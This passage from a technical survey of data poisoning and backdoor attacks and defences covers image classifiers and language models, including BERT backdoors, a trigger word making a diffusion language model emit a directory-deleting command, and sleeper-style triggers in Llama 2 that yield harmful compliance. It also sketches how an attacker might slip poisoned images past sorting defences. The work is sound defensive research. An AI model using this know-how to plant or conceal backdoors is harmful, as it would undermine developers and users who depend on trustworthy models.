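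Their attack takes a network trained on clean data and uses 250 PGD steps to perturb each training image within a budget of 8/255. One version perturbs all the dog images towards the class "cat" but keeps their label as "dog". A ResNet-18 trained normally on these images had a clean test accuracy of 7.25%, compared with 6.25% when the attack had no chosen target class. Both are below the 10% expected from guessing.

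These networks reached 99.99% accuracy on the poisoned training images but classified only about 6% of the same images correctly once the perturbations were removed. They had learned to associate faint cat features with the label "dog", so they classified clean images of cats as dogs. To test this explanation, Fowl and colleagues gave each poisoned image the label that matched its perturbation. Test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The perturbations therefore contained real information about the classes, but the poisoned data had paired it with the wrong labels.

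Other defences mostly failed, with mixup reaching 15.86% accuracy and differentially private training 24.61%. But adversarial training is harder to recommend for larger datasets. Fowl and colleagues note that it lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 47.91% even when the data are clean.

A modest supply of clean data would reduce the need for any defence. With half of CIFAR-10 left clean, ordinary training on the full dataset reached 92.20% accuracy, compared with 92.48% from the clean half alone, so the poisoned images added nothing useful but did little damage. Availability poisoning of this kind is therefore mainly a threat when almost all the data come from the attacker.

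### Lower robust accuracy with higher clean accuracy

The risk bound covers only clean accuracy. Tao, Feng and colleagues showed in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) that poisoning can make an adversarially trained network less robust while raising its clean accuracy. They call this a stability attack. It uses helpful perturbations, which lower the loss of the network used to craft them, after that network has been briefly adversarially trained with a small budget of 2/255.

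The simple model explains why this works. The attacker now strengthens every feature by $\varepsilon$, so the strong feature has mean $(1+\varepsilon)y$ and the weak ones have mean $(\eta+\varepsilon)y$. Adversarial training with a budget $\varepsilon_d$ reduces each of these means by up to $\varepsilon_d$. For the label $+1$, this leaves

$$1 + \varepsilon - \varepsilon_d \quad \text{and} \quad \eta + \varepsilon - \varepsilon_d.$$

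If $\varepsilon_d = \varepsilon$, these are 1 and $\eta$, the means of the clean data. The defender's perturbations only cancel the attacker's, so the result is the same classifier as ordinary training on clean data. With the numbers used earlier and $\varepsilon = 2\eta$, that classifier is right 98.7% of the time on clean inputs but at most 9% of the time under attack. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be right about 84% of the time under attack. The defender needs a budget of $\varepsilon + \eta$ to get that classifier, because this budget reduces the weak features' means to zero.

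For data in general, a budget of $2\varepsilon$ is enough. In the pixel example, the attacker moved the training pixel from 100 to 108. At test time, an attacker can move the same pixel anywhere between 92 and 108. All these values are within 16 of 108, so training with a budget of 16 covers them. In symbols, if $x$ is the original, $\hat{x}$ the poisoned version and $x'$ the input at test time,

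$$\|x' - \hat{x}\| \le \|x' - x\| + \|x - \hat{x}\| \le 2\varepsilon.$$

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when the attacker perturbed every training image by up to 8/255. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training data | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.17% | 50.63% |
| Poisoned with adversarial examples, as in Fowl and colleagues | 8/255 | 77.35% | 49.95% |
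| Poisoned by the stability attack | 8/255 | 88.07% | 37.61% |
| Poisoned by the stability attack | 14/255 | 80.00% | 52.92% |

Availability poisoning is normally easy to notice because test accuracy collapses, but a developer checking only clean accuracy would think this network was better than usual. The developer would have to measure robust accuracy on images from a trusted source to detect the damage.

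The best budget was 14/255 for PGD-based training and 12/255 for TRADES. Tao and colleagues therefore recommend at most $2\varepsilon$, and about $1.5\varepsilon$ to $1.75\varepsilon$ in practice. The developer has to guess $\varepsilon$, and checking each guess takes a full run of adversarial training. The larger budget also lowered clean accuracy by 8 points compared with training on the same poisoned data at 8/255.

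This attack also requires the attacker to control most of the dataset. When 20% of the images were poisoned, robust accuracy was 50.56%, practically the same as with clean data. It fell to 46.98% when 60% were poisoned and to 41.51% when 90% were.

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) reports a much larger fall, from 51.71% to 0.57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on the training images was over 95% with poisoning, compared with about 70% on clean data. Clean test accuracy was also very poor, which makes this attack easier to notice than the stability attack. The risk bound doesn't rule out such a collapse if the poison exceeds the training budget or the network generalises badly.

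### Entangled features

In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) present a poisoning attack that lowered the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network by 13.31% on CIFAR-10, with the training and poison perturbation budgets both at 8/255. They equate this with discarding 83% of the training data, leaving 8,500 of the 50,000 images. Many researchers had concluded that poisoning could hardly reduce clean accuracy when the training budget was at least as large as the poison's.

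The EntF attack is designed to make different classes share features. Wen and colleagues' published code first trains a reference network, then computes the average features (centroid) of each class, and finally perturbs the images. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes the attack's two variants. In feature space, EntF-push moves each image away from its own class's centroid, and EntF-pull moves each image towards the nearest centroid of another class.

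EntF raises the right-hand side of the risk bound, so the bound still holds but guarantees very little. Suppose cats have a brightness of 100 and dogs 120. With a budget of 8, adversarial training on clean data covers 92 to 108 for cats and 112 to 128 for dogs, and a network can easily separate the two ranges. If the attacker moves the cats to 108 and the dogs to 112, the ranges become 100 to 116 and 104 to 120. These overlap, so no classifier can be right everywhere in both. The originals are still inside their ranges, as the theorem requires, but the training objective no longer clearly favours a network that classifies them correctly.

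Wen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as seven times what earlier attacks achieved, which would put those attacks at just under two points. That factor probably depends on the training set-up, since the adversarial examples of Fowl and colleagues lowered accuracy by 4.8 points in the experiments on stability attacks. EntF also worked when the training budget $\varepsilon$ was larger, so a developer can't count on raising it to fix the problem.

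### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks still lower test accuracy under adversarial training. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a test accuracy of 74.5% after PGD-based training on its poisoned data, 21.5% lower than after training on the original data. The implied baseline of 96% looks like the result of ordinary training. If so, part of the difference comes from adversarial training itself, which usually lowers accuracy even on clean data.

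Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, look for a defence that lowers clean accuracy less. They first train a network on the poisoned data until it relies on the poison's patterns. They then use gradients to search up to 18 image operations, such as shearing and blurring, for the combinations that most increase this network's loss while keeping the image recognisable. Training a new network on the altered images should force it to learn something other than the poison.

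With learned augmentation, Dang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 80.0% accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10 poisoned with error-minimising noise, an attack that makes the training images too easy to fit, and 85.88% against another attack, NTGA. Adversarial training reached 83.67% and 82.99% against these two attacks in the 2022 experiments of Tao and colleagues. The set-ups differ, but learned augmentation doesn't appear to be clearly better. It also transferred poorly, since when Dang and colleagues applied operations learned on one kind of poison to others, randomly chosen operations worked better in two cases.

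The risk bound does not apply to some poisons because they change images by more than the ball allows. Dang and colleagues mention one that changes a single pixel in each training image and another that applies a different filter to each class. Turning a pixel from black to white, like adding a patch trigger, moves an image far outside an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, changing all three of the pixel's values also gives an $L_2$ distance of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, more than three times the budget of 0.5 used earlier.

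A developer who knows where the pattern is can choose a perturbation set that covers it. Tao and colleagues tested this on images made by stacking a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Ordinary networks used only the digit, so when the digits were random, a VGG-16 network was right 49.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 on the whole image raised accuracy only to 51.6%. Adversarial training that allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph raised it to 91.2%, but a developer facing an unknown poison wouldn't know which part of the image to leave unchanged.

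### Why the bound does not protect against backdoors

A typical patch backdoor does not meet the theorem's conditions. A changed label counts as an infinite distance, so dirty-label poisoning falls outside the theorem's ball whatever the budget. A clean-label patch usually falls outside it too, because it changes pixel values by large amounts.

We can extend the bound to an attacker who changes a share $\rho$ of the samples in any way and moves the rest by at most $\varepsilon$. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the changed samples can add at most $\rho$ to the average:

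$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f, D) \le \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f, \widehat{D}) + \rho.$$

With 250 poisoned images out of 50,000, $\rho$ is only 0.005. But the left-hand side is still the error on clean inputs, which is already low for a backdoored network. A truck with a checkerboard isn't a clean input, and it lies outside the ball around the original photograph. A network can therefore have a very low adversarial risk and still classify every such truck as a bird. Tao and colleagues cite the finding that adversarial training may strengthen backdoors, and they claim protection only against availability poisoning.

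The $2\varepsilon$ result does bound the average loss on images with faint clean-label triggers. If the trigger changes no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, a triggered test image is within $\varepsilon$ of its clean version, and the adversarial risk on the poisoned data at a budget of $2\varepsilon$ limits the average loss on triggered images. In practice this bound is weak, because adversarially trained networks misclassify about half of perturbed CIFAR-10 test images even at 8/255, and doubling the budget makes the task harder. A 50% bound on the error would still allow the backdoor to work on half of all triggered images.

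## Using adversarial perturbations to find poisoned samples

Adversarial training can strengthen triggers that survive its perturbations, but this resistance may also help developers find the poisoned images. Before training the final model, they can slightly perturb every training image, check which images keep their predicted labels, and sort the dataset accordingly. Theoretical results for simpler models explain when adversarial training can reveal poisoned data and why sorting matters.

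### Memorization capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* analyses when a backdoor is possible. It considers two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and assumes that the true classifier $h^*$ is in the set $\mathcal{H}$ of models available to the learner. The attacker adds a trigger to samples of one class and gives them the other label. The trigger doesn't change a sample's true class, so a truck with a checkerboard is still a truck. The learner picks a model with as few training errors as possible.

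The memorization capacity is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some model $\hat{h}$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \;\text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1.$$

Memorisation capacity counts how many groups of inputs a model could label arbitrarily without making errors on natural data. It describes a whole class of models and a data distribution, unlike Feldman's memorisation score, which describes one training sample. If we count only groups of inputs that the attacker can produce by adding a trigger, a backdoor is possible exactly when the capacity is at least 1, and a capacity of $k$ lets the attacker plant $k$ different backdoors at once.

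Linear classifiers give a simple example of a backdoor. Suppose each input has two numbers. The first, $x_1$, lies between $-1$ and $1$, and its sign gives the class. The second, $x_2$, is a corner pixel that is always 0 in natural images, so the value of $c$ doesn't affect how the classifier $\mathrm{sign}(x_1 + c\,x_2)$ labels them. An attacker can add a trigger to some training images by setting $x_2 = 1$, and label those images $+1$. A classifier with $c = 2$ fits all the data and assigns the label $+1$ to every image that has the trigger. More generally, if natural inputs occupy only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d - s$. When $d$ is large enough, a random direction probably works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data.

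A backdoor is impossible if natural inputs fill a disc around the origin without gaps and the learner uses linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. Any boundary other than the true one misclassifies a wedge of the disc. Natural inputs sometimes fall in that wedge, so the capacity is zero because the learner can't change any labels without misclassifying some natural inputs.

More flexible models can have spare capacity even when natural inputs fill the whole domain. Suppose the true label changes $s$ times between 0 and 1, and the model's label can change up to $d$ times. Flipping the label at a single point uses two changes, so the spare capacity is at least $\lfloor (d-s)/2 \rfloor$. With $s = 2$ and $d = 10$, this bound is 4. Large image networks presumably have plenty of spare capacity, since they can fit random labels on an entire dataset.

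### When adversarial training reveals poisoned data

The same paper proves that adversarial training can protect a learner from a backdoor under certain conditions. The learner minimises the robust loss

$$\mathcal{L}(h, S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y) \in S} \; \max_{t \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{1}\{h(t(x)) \ne y\},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of allowed triggers, including no trigger at all. This is the share of training samples that some allowed trigger can push to a wrong answer. If the lowest achievable loss is above a threshold, the learner rejects the dataset as poisoned. Otherwise, the learner keeps the classifier.

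A robust classifier can't fit the poisoned samples. If it classifies trucks correctly under every allowed trigger, it classifies a truck with a checkerboard as a truck. The poisoned images are trucks with a checkerboard, labelled "bird", so the classifier gets them wrong, and its loss is at least roughly the fraction of samples that are poisoned. If the loss is low instead, the classifier is right on nearly all the clean samples under every allowed trigger, so the backdoor doesn't work.

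A linear example shows how smoothness can prevent a backdoor. Suppose a classifier must give birds a score $\langle w, x\rangle$ of at least 1 and trucks a score of at most $-1$, and the trigger moves an input by at most $\gamma$. The trigger has to raise a truck's score by at least 2 to give it a bird's score, which requires $\|w\| \ge 2/\gamma$. A learner restricted to $\|w\| \le 1/\gamma$ can't fit the backdoor, and if there are enough poisoned samples, its training loss stays above zero.

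The general theorem assumes that the learner knows a perturbation set containing the trigger and can find the true minimum of the robust loss. It also assumes that some available model classifies all natural inputs correctly with and without the trigger. Finally, it assumes enough data for every model's robust training loss to be close to its robust loss on new inputs, a property called uniform convergence.

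Uniform convergence is the assumption that fails most clearly for large networks. The paper notes that standard uniform convergence arguments don't explain how neural networks generalise. Adversarially trained networks can reach almost 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images but only about 50% on test images. Such a network could fit both the clean and the poisoned trucks, since they come from different photographs, and still classify a new truck with the trigger as a bird. Its low training loss would then be weak evidence of whether it has a backdoor. The other assumptions are doubtful too, because PGD only approximates the worst perturbation and a developer usually doesn't know the trigger.

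In the MNIST experiment from the same paper, however, the loss behaved much as the theory predicts. The training budget covered the X-shaped trigger.

| Poisoned share of the training data | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training loss | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

The loss rises by about the fraction of the data that is poisoned. But the network was small and trained for only two epochs, so it had little time to memorise the poisoned digits. The test would also miss a light attack, because poisoning 0.5% of the data, for example, should raise the loss by only about 0.005, and the paper's estimates, based on 5,000 sampled images, can be off by about 0.02.

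### Filtering and robust generalisation

Removing poisoned samples and learning a robust classifier from poisoned data turn out to be nearly equivalent problems in this theory. If a filter removes enough of the poisoned samples and few clean ones, adversarial training on the rest produces a robust classifier. The proof of the other direction turns a robust learning algorithm into a filter:

1. Split the training data randomly into two halves.
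2. Train a robust classifier on each half.
3. Use each classifier on the other half, and delete every sample whose given label it disagrees with.

A robust classifier classifies the image of a truck with the checkerboard as a truck. This doesn't match the image's label, "bird", so the method removes the image. It keeps most clean images. For the method to work when a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is poisoned, the learning algorithm must tolerate a poisoned fraction of $2\alpha$, and $\alpha$ can be at most 1/6. The paper attributes the factor of 2 to a limitation of its analysis.

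This equivalence concerns the amount of data needed. It extends to computation only when the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as with some linear classifiers. It also covers only dirty-label poisoning, because in clean-label poisoning the robust classifier predicts the given label, so the filter would keep the poisoned image.

### Sorting images by their resistance to perturbation

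Developers can sort poisoned images from clean ones without a robust classifier. An adversarial perturbation of 2/255 changes an ordinarily trained network's prediction on most clean training images. The prediction often stays the same for a poisoned image with a visible patch, because the network relies heavily on the patch and a change of two brightness levels hardly alters the patch.

This reverses the idea that poisoned samples are the ones that are hard for a network to fit. The sort identifies triggered images because the network has learned their common pattern so well. It would probably miss a single mislabelled image of a truck, which has no trigger to keep its prediction stable under perturbation.

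Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense, presented at AAAI 2025, is one of several defences that sort samples by how they respond to perturbation. A-ABL and AdvrBD do this in quite different ways.

### A-ABL

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, divide backdoors into two categories. Category A triggers, mostly visible patches, resist small perturbations. Category B triggers are fainter, and small perturbations change the network's prediction on them as easily as on clean images. Their defence, A-ABL, has three stages:

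1. Train a network ordinarily on the whole dataset for 20 epochs, so that it learns any backdoor.
2. Attack every training image in five steps with a budget of 2/255. Discard the images whose loss stays low, using a threshold that an algorithm chooses to separate the low and high losses as well as possible.
3. Train a new network on the remaining images with PGD-based adversarial training at 8/255.

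The sort doesn't need to find Category B images, because adversarial training can handle them.

They tested seven attacks on a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, they poisoned 10% of the dataset, except for Label Consistent, a clean-label attack, where they poisoned half of the target class. BadNets and Trojan use fixed patches. IAB and SSBA give each image its own trigger, and SSBA's is nearly invisible. Blend is the faint cartoon overlay, at 0.1 opacity. The table shows how much poison remained after sorting and how often each attack succeeded under different kinds of training.

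| Attack | Poisoned share after sorting | Success: ordinary training on sorted data | Success: adversarial training on all data | Success: A-ABL | Clean accuracy: A-ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (A) | 0.13% | 4.53% | 100% | 1.26% | 83.59% |
| Trojan (A) | 0.06% | 1.56% | 100% | 1.44% | 83.32% |
| Label Consistent (A) | 0.00% | 0.63% | 99.97% | 0.59% | 83.98% |
| IAB (A) | 0.32% | 99.93% | 99.83% | 6.88% | 83.51% |
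| Blend (B) | 10.04% | 99.95% | 3.37% | 2.59% | 82.68% |
| SSBA (B) | 10.49% | 100% | 7.57% | 4.94% | 82.89% |
| WaNet (B) | 11.52% | 98.60% | 3.61% | 3.31% | 80.34% |

Adversarial training alone failed against all four Category A attacks, as Weng and colleagues' results would suggest, and sorting alone did nothing against the Category B attacks. The combination works because sorting removes most of the images whose triggers adversarial training would strengthen, and adversarial training counters the triggers that sorting misses.

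Results were similar on two other datasets. On GTSRB, a set of traffic signs, average attack success fell from 55.35% with adversarial training alone to 1.29% with A-ABL. On Tiny ImageNet, it fell from 58.21% to 1.83%.

Adversarial training, rather than sorting, causes most of the loss of clean accuracy. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, A-ABL reached 83.77% and adversarial training alone reached 83.47%. Anti-backdoor learning, which doesn't use adversarial training, averaged 88.49% across the seven attacks, but the WaNet attack still succeeded against it 55.81% of the time. A-ABL's lower clean accuracy is easier to justify for a developer who also wants adversarial robustness, since its robust accuracy was about 47%.

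The sort also discards many clean images. On unpoisoned GTSRB it removed about half the dataset, although clean accuracy was only 1.8 points lower than with adversarial training alone. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that the discarded images matter less because they are far from the decision boundary. For the same reason, the sort may also harm rare images less than a filter that removes high-loss samples.

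The perturbation step is particularly useful when there are few poisoned images. With 10% of the data poisoned by BadNets, the network learned the poisoned images faster than the clean ones, so ordinary training loss was enough to identify them. At 1%, this difference disappeared, but the poisoned images still had a clearly lower loss after adversarial perturbation. A-ABL kept attack success below 5% for all six attacks tested at this rate. At 20%, WaNet succeeded 14.28% of the time and clean accuracy fell to 72.17%. WaNet also adds warped images as noise, so in this case the attacker had altered 60% of the dataset.

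### AdvrBD

Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train a Backdoor-Robust Model on a Poisoned Dataset*, use perturbations only to find a few images that are almost certainly clean. Their defence, AdvrBD, then uses those images to find the rest:

1. Train a network on the poisoned data. Replace a random patch of each training image with an adversarial perturbation, and measure how much the network's output changes.
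2. Take the images with the largest changes as clean. Make the network unlearn them by raising its loss on them, while it continues to train on the other images. Repeat this with a growing set of clean images.
3. Run the resulting network on the whole training set. It has lost most of its ability to classify ordinary images but still responds to the trigger. Treat the images it misclassifies as clean and those it gets "right" as poisoned.
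4. Train a new network ordinarily on the clean images. Optionally, give the suspected images new labels predicted by this network and fine-tune on the full dataset.

They tested eight attacks with 5% of the data poisoned. SIG is a clean-label attack that adds a faint wave pattern to the image, and PhysicalBA pastes a logo onto it. TaCT, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch are designed to evade detection. The table shows ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 without the optional relabelling.

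| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AdvrBD | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, AdvrBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.20% | 0.00% | 92.00% | 85.72% |
| Blend | 99.90% | 0.00% | 84.50% | 85.71% |
| SIG | 95.40% | 2.64% | 84.70% | 87.69% |
| WaNet | 51.30% | 0.00% | 82.80% | 83.63% |
| PhysicalBA | 100% | 0.00% | 91.60% | 82.97% |
| TaCT | 63.20% | 0.00% | 82.10% | 82.42% |
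| Adaptive-Blend | 53.30% | 0.00% | 84.00% | 83.30% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 37.30% | 0.00% | 84.80% | 82.86% |

Relabelling raised average clean accuracy from 84.29% to 86.65%. This is close to the accuracy of the undefended networks, but those networks were weak. Even on unpoisoned data, the ordinary network reached only 87.86%, compared with about 94–95% for undefended networks in other studies. AdvrBD also reduced clean accuracy much more on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 9,469 training images. Across the five standard attacks, clean accuracy there averaged 94.14% without a defence and 70.20% with AdvrBD. Pu and colleagues suggest that losing even a little data hurts training on such a small dataset.

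They also offer a theorem to explain why poisoned images resist perturbation. They replace the network with a simpler kernel method and show that a perturbed triggered image keeps the attacker's label as the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones. With 5% of the data poisoned, there are 19 clean images for every poisoned one, so the theorem has little bearing on these experiments.

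The two papers' results for Blend conflict. Zhao and Wressnegger found that its poisoned images are as easy to perturb as clean ones, while Pu and colleagues found that most of them resist perturbation. Pu and colleagues used an overlay with an opacity of 0.2, twice what Zhao and Wressnegger used, and perturbed only a patch of each image, which leaves the rest of the overlay untouched. Neither group tested which difference matters more, but resistance evidently depends on the perturbation as well as on the trigger.

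### Sorting errors and deliberately fragile triggers

The IAB results show that a small sorting error can be enough to implant a backdoor. After A-ABL's sort, only 0.32% of the remaining images (about 130) were poisoned, yet ordinary training on that set produced a backdoor that worked 99.93% of the time. Adversarial training reduced this to 6.88%. AdvrBD finishes with ordinary training, so it lacks this protection if its sort misses a similar number of images. Pu and colleagues did not test IAB.

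A-ABL can also fail if it misses too many poisoned images. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, 250 images with a checkerboard were enough for a 100% attack success rate under adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 12/255. If A-ABL's sort missed 5% of 5,000 patched images, it would also leave 250.

An attacker could also make the poisoned images easy to perturb so that they pass the sort. The simplest way is to use a faint trigger, but this moves the attack into Category B, where adversarial training usually works, though it failed against the invisible trigger of Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues. Semantic backdoors, such as flowers added to the "truck" class, might also get through both stages, since a small perturbation may change the network's prediction on a flower as easily as on a real truck.

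A visible patch might also pass the sort if the network relied on it less. The sort measures whether a perturbation changes the prediction, which can happen even when the patch stays intact. The attacker could add the patch to some extra, correctly labelled images so that the network learns to give it less weight. Poisoned images would then be closer to the decision boundary and easier to perturb. If they passed the sort, adversarial training couldn't erase the patch and might strengthen it. The extra images would also weaken the backdoor in the final network, so it is unclear how well this would work.

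Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch already use such extra images, and AdvrBD stopped both. But both attacks were designed to evade defences that look for clusters of poisoned images in a network's internal representations, not defences that use perturbations to sort images. Zhao and Wressnegger tested no attack adapted to A-ABL. So neither AdvrBD nor A-ABL has faced an attacker who chose the trigger to get poisoned images past its sorting step.

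## Distillation when the teacher or its data may carry a backdoor

Sorting defences try to keep poisoned samples out of the final model's training data. Distillation can instead train a student on a teacher's outputs and ignore the dataset's labels. Whether this removes a backdoor depends on what the attacker has poisoned: the model that a developer wants to repair, the teacher that a new student copies, or only the data used to distil a clean teacher into a student.

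Most of the results follow from the fact that a student learns to copy its teacher only on the transfer data, the inputs used for distillation. Suppose a teacher has a backdoor that makes it classify every truck with a checkerboard as a bird, but the transfer data contain no checkerboards. A new student is then not trained to copy this error, and will normally recognise such trucks by their usual features.

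By the same reasoning, distillation will fail if the student already has the backdoor, because training on clean inputs barely affects it. A clean teacher can also pass on a backdoor if an attacker finds inputs that the teacher gets wrong.

Nearly all the studies of these cases use plain distillation. Unlike ARD, none of the defences trains the student on adversarial examples. The one study that uses adversarial examples uses them as part of the attack.

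### Repairing a poisoned model

Neural attention distillation, which Yige Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets a developer repair a backdoored network instead of training a new one. It uses a small set of clean, labelled images, about 5% of the training set in the original experiments. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on these images, which weakens the backdoor, and uses this copy as the teacher. The original network, as the student, then trains on the same images to classify them correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the image each layer responds most strongly.

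If a layer's output $F$ consists of channels $F_1, \dots, F_C$, its attention map and the student's loss are

$$A(F) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} |F_c|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{A(F^l_{\text{teacher}})}{\|A(F^l_{\text{teacher}})\|_2} - \frac{A(F^l_{\theta})}{\|A(F^l_{\theta})\|_2} \right\|_2,$$

where $l$ runs over the chosen layers. The developer doesn't need to know anything about the trigger. But the clean images contain no trigger, so the method can weaken the backdoor only indirectly, by changing features that clean and triggered images share. This may be why some of the backdoor remained in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, particularly on CIFAR-100.

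Later repair methods train on the trigger itself. Zhengxian Wu, Wanli Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BeDKD*, tested theirs on BERT, a small language model, trained to classify texts. On SST2, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, they planted six backdoors with triggers ranging from rare words to a whole style of writing. The attacks succeeded 95.95% of the time on average. Plain distillation from the backdoored model, using clean reviews, lowered this only to 92.91%. We would expect this if the student starts as a copy of its teacher, as it does in BeDKD, because the two models then give identical outputs on every clean review and matching the teacher changes nothing at first.

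BeDKD alternates between two kinds of training. "Trust" distillation uses clean reviews with their correct labels and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trust}} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$ compares the student's outputs and internal states with the teacher's, and $\lambda = 0.3$. "Punish" distillation applies the same loss to poisoned reviews with the sign reversed. If a hostile review contains the trigger and the label "positive", ordinary training would raise the student's probability for "positive", and the reversed loss lowers it. The teacher is the backdoored model throughout, so the student learns to imitate it on clean text and to depart from it on triggered text. The paper calls this adversarial knowledge distillation, but it involves no adversarial examples.

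BeDKD needs 320 clean samples per class and 32 poisoned ones. It finds the poisoned samples in the training set by fine-tuning another copy of the backdoored model on clean reviews with deliberately false labels. This copy loses its ability to classify ordinary reviews but still responds to the trigger, much like the network that AdvrBD uses for sorting. If the copy and the original give nearly the same probabilities for a training review, the review is probably poisoned. For the writing-style trigger, this test missed 50.23% of the poisoned reviews and wrongly flagged only 1.49% of the clean ones. Missing half does little harm because BeDKD needs only 32 poisoned samples and doesn't have to clean the dataset.

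BeDKD reduced the average attack success rate on SST2 to 1.79%, while clean accuracy rose from 90.27% before the repair to 90.60%. Combining the search for poisoned reviews with plain distillation left a success rate of 43.28%, so the reversed loss accounted for much of the improvement.

More clean data did not always lower the attack success rate. Against the writing-style trigger, 80 clean reviews per class gave an attack success rate of 1.94% and a clean accuracy of 87.84%. With 640 per class, attack success rose to 10.09% and clean accuracy to 90.71%. Zhengxian Wu and colleagues attribute the higher attack success to the balance between the two kinds of training, since the number of poisoned reviews stayed at 32.

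The clean samples don't have to come from the original dataset either. For a model that detects offensive posts, the method also worked with samples from a separate hate-speech dataset, with an average attack success rate of 1.02%, and with text written by GPT-4o, with an average of 1.54%. But the GPT-4o text lowered clean accuracy by about 2.7 percentage points.

### Self-distillation with a known trigger

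If the developer knows the trigger, the backdoored model can serve as its own clean teacher. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a defence called UNMASK. A masked diffusion language model starts with an entirely blank answer and fills in many positions at once, over several steps. In one of the paper's backdoored models, adding "Please" to a coding request could trigger a command that deletes a directory.

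UNMASK first has to find the trigger. It scores each word (more exactly, each token) in a prompt by multiplying two quantities. One is the word's influence, meaning how much the model's first predictions for the answer change when a blank replaces the word. The other is its independence from the rest of the prompt,

$$\frac{m}{m + c},$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model assigns to the word given the rest of the prompt, and $m$ is its probability when the whole prompt is blank. Suppose a word has $m = 0.001$. If the surrounding prompt makes it less likely, with $c = 0.0001$, its independence is about 0.91. If the prompt makes it much more likely, with $c = 0.2$, its independence is about 0.005. A trigger should score highly on both measures because it controls the answer but has little to do with the rest of the request.

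For the repair, the teacher is a frozen copy of the backdoored model, and the student starts from the same weights. With $x$ for a clean prompt and $x \oplus t$ for the same prompt with the trigger inserted, the loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x) \,\|\, p_\theta(x \oplus t)\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x) \,\|\, p_\theta(x)\big),$$

summed over the positions in the answer. The teacher receives only the prompt without the trigger, so it gives a normal answer although it still contains the backdoor. The first term trains the student to give that answer when the trigger is present. The second term is zero at the start and keeps the student's behaviour on clean prompts from drifting.

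The first term has the same form as ARD's loss, but it applies the attacker's trigger to the student's input instead of an adversarial perturbation. The student therefore trains on the trigger itself, which adversarial perturbations often fail to cover.

Wang and colleagues tested the repair on 40 backdoored models, covering two attacks and four model architectures. The repair used 512 unlabelled clean prompts and updated only a small set of added weights. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while the average quality of answers to clean prompts, which another language model rated from 1 to 5, went from 3.57 to 3.56. But backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests still worked 4–5% of the time, and one model's quality rating dropped from 3.76 to 3.38.

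The repair depends on finding the trigger, which UNMASK can do only if the developer has a prompt that contains it. The detector flagged 99.3% of triggered inputs at a false-positive rate of 5%, and it located the trigger correctly more than 99% of the time on average.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoor to change the model's first predictions as little as possible, which should lower the influence score. This constraint cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 6%, but the result doesn't rule out better ways to hide a trigger from the detector.

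### A poisoned teacher and a new student

A developer can use a backdoored model to train a new one instead of repairing it. Developers often distil a smaller language model from a larger one that someone else has published, and a backdoor in the larger model might carry over to the smaller one.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, first tested six existing backdoors that make Llama 2, a language model from Meta, comply with harmful requests. They distilled each backdoored teacher into a clean Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, as the transfer data. The student matched the teacher's logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities for the next word. They sent 300 harmful requests to each model and had another language model judge the responses. The table shows how often the models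 gave a harmful response.

| Backdoor and trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one rare word | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| MTBA, any one of several words | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA, several words together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Sleeper, a phrase naming the year | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| VPI, mention of a topic | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
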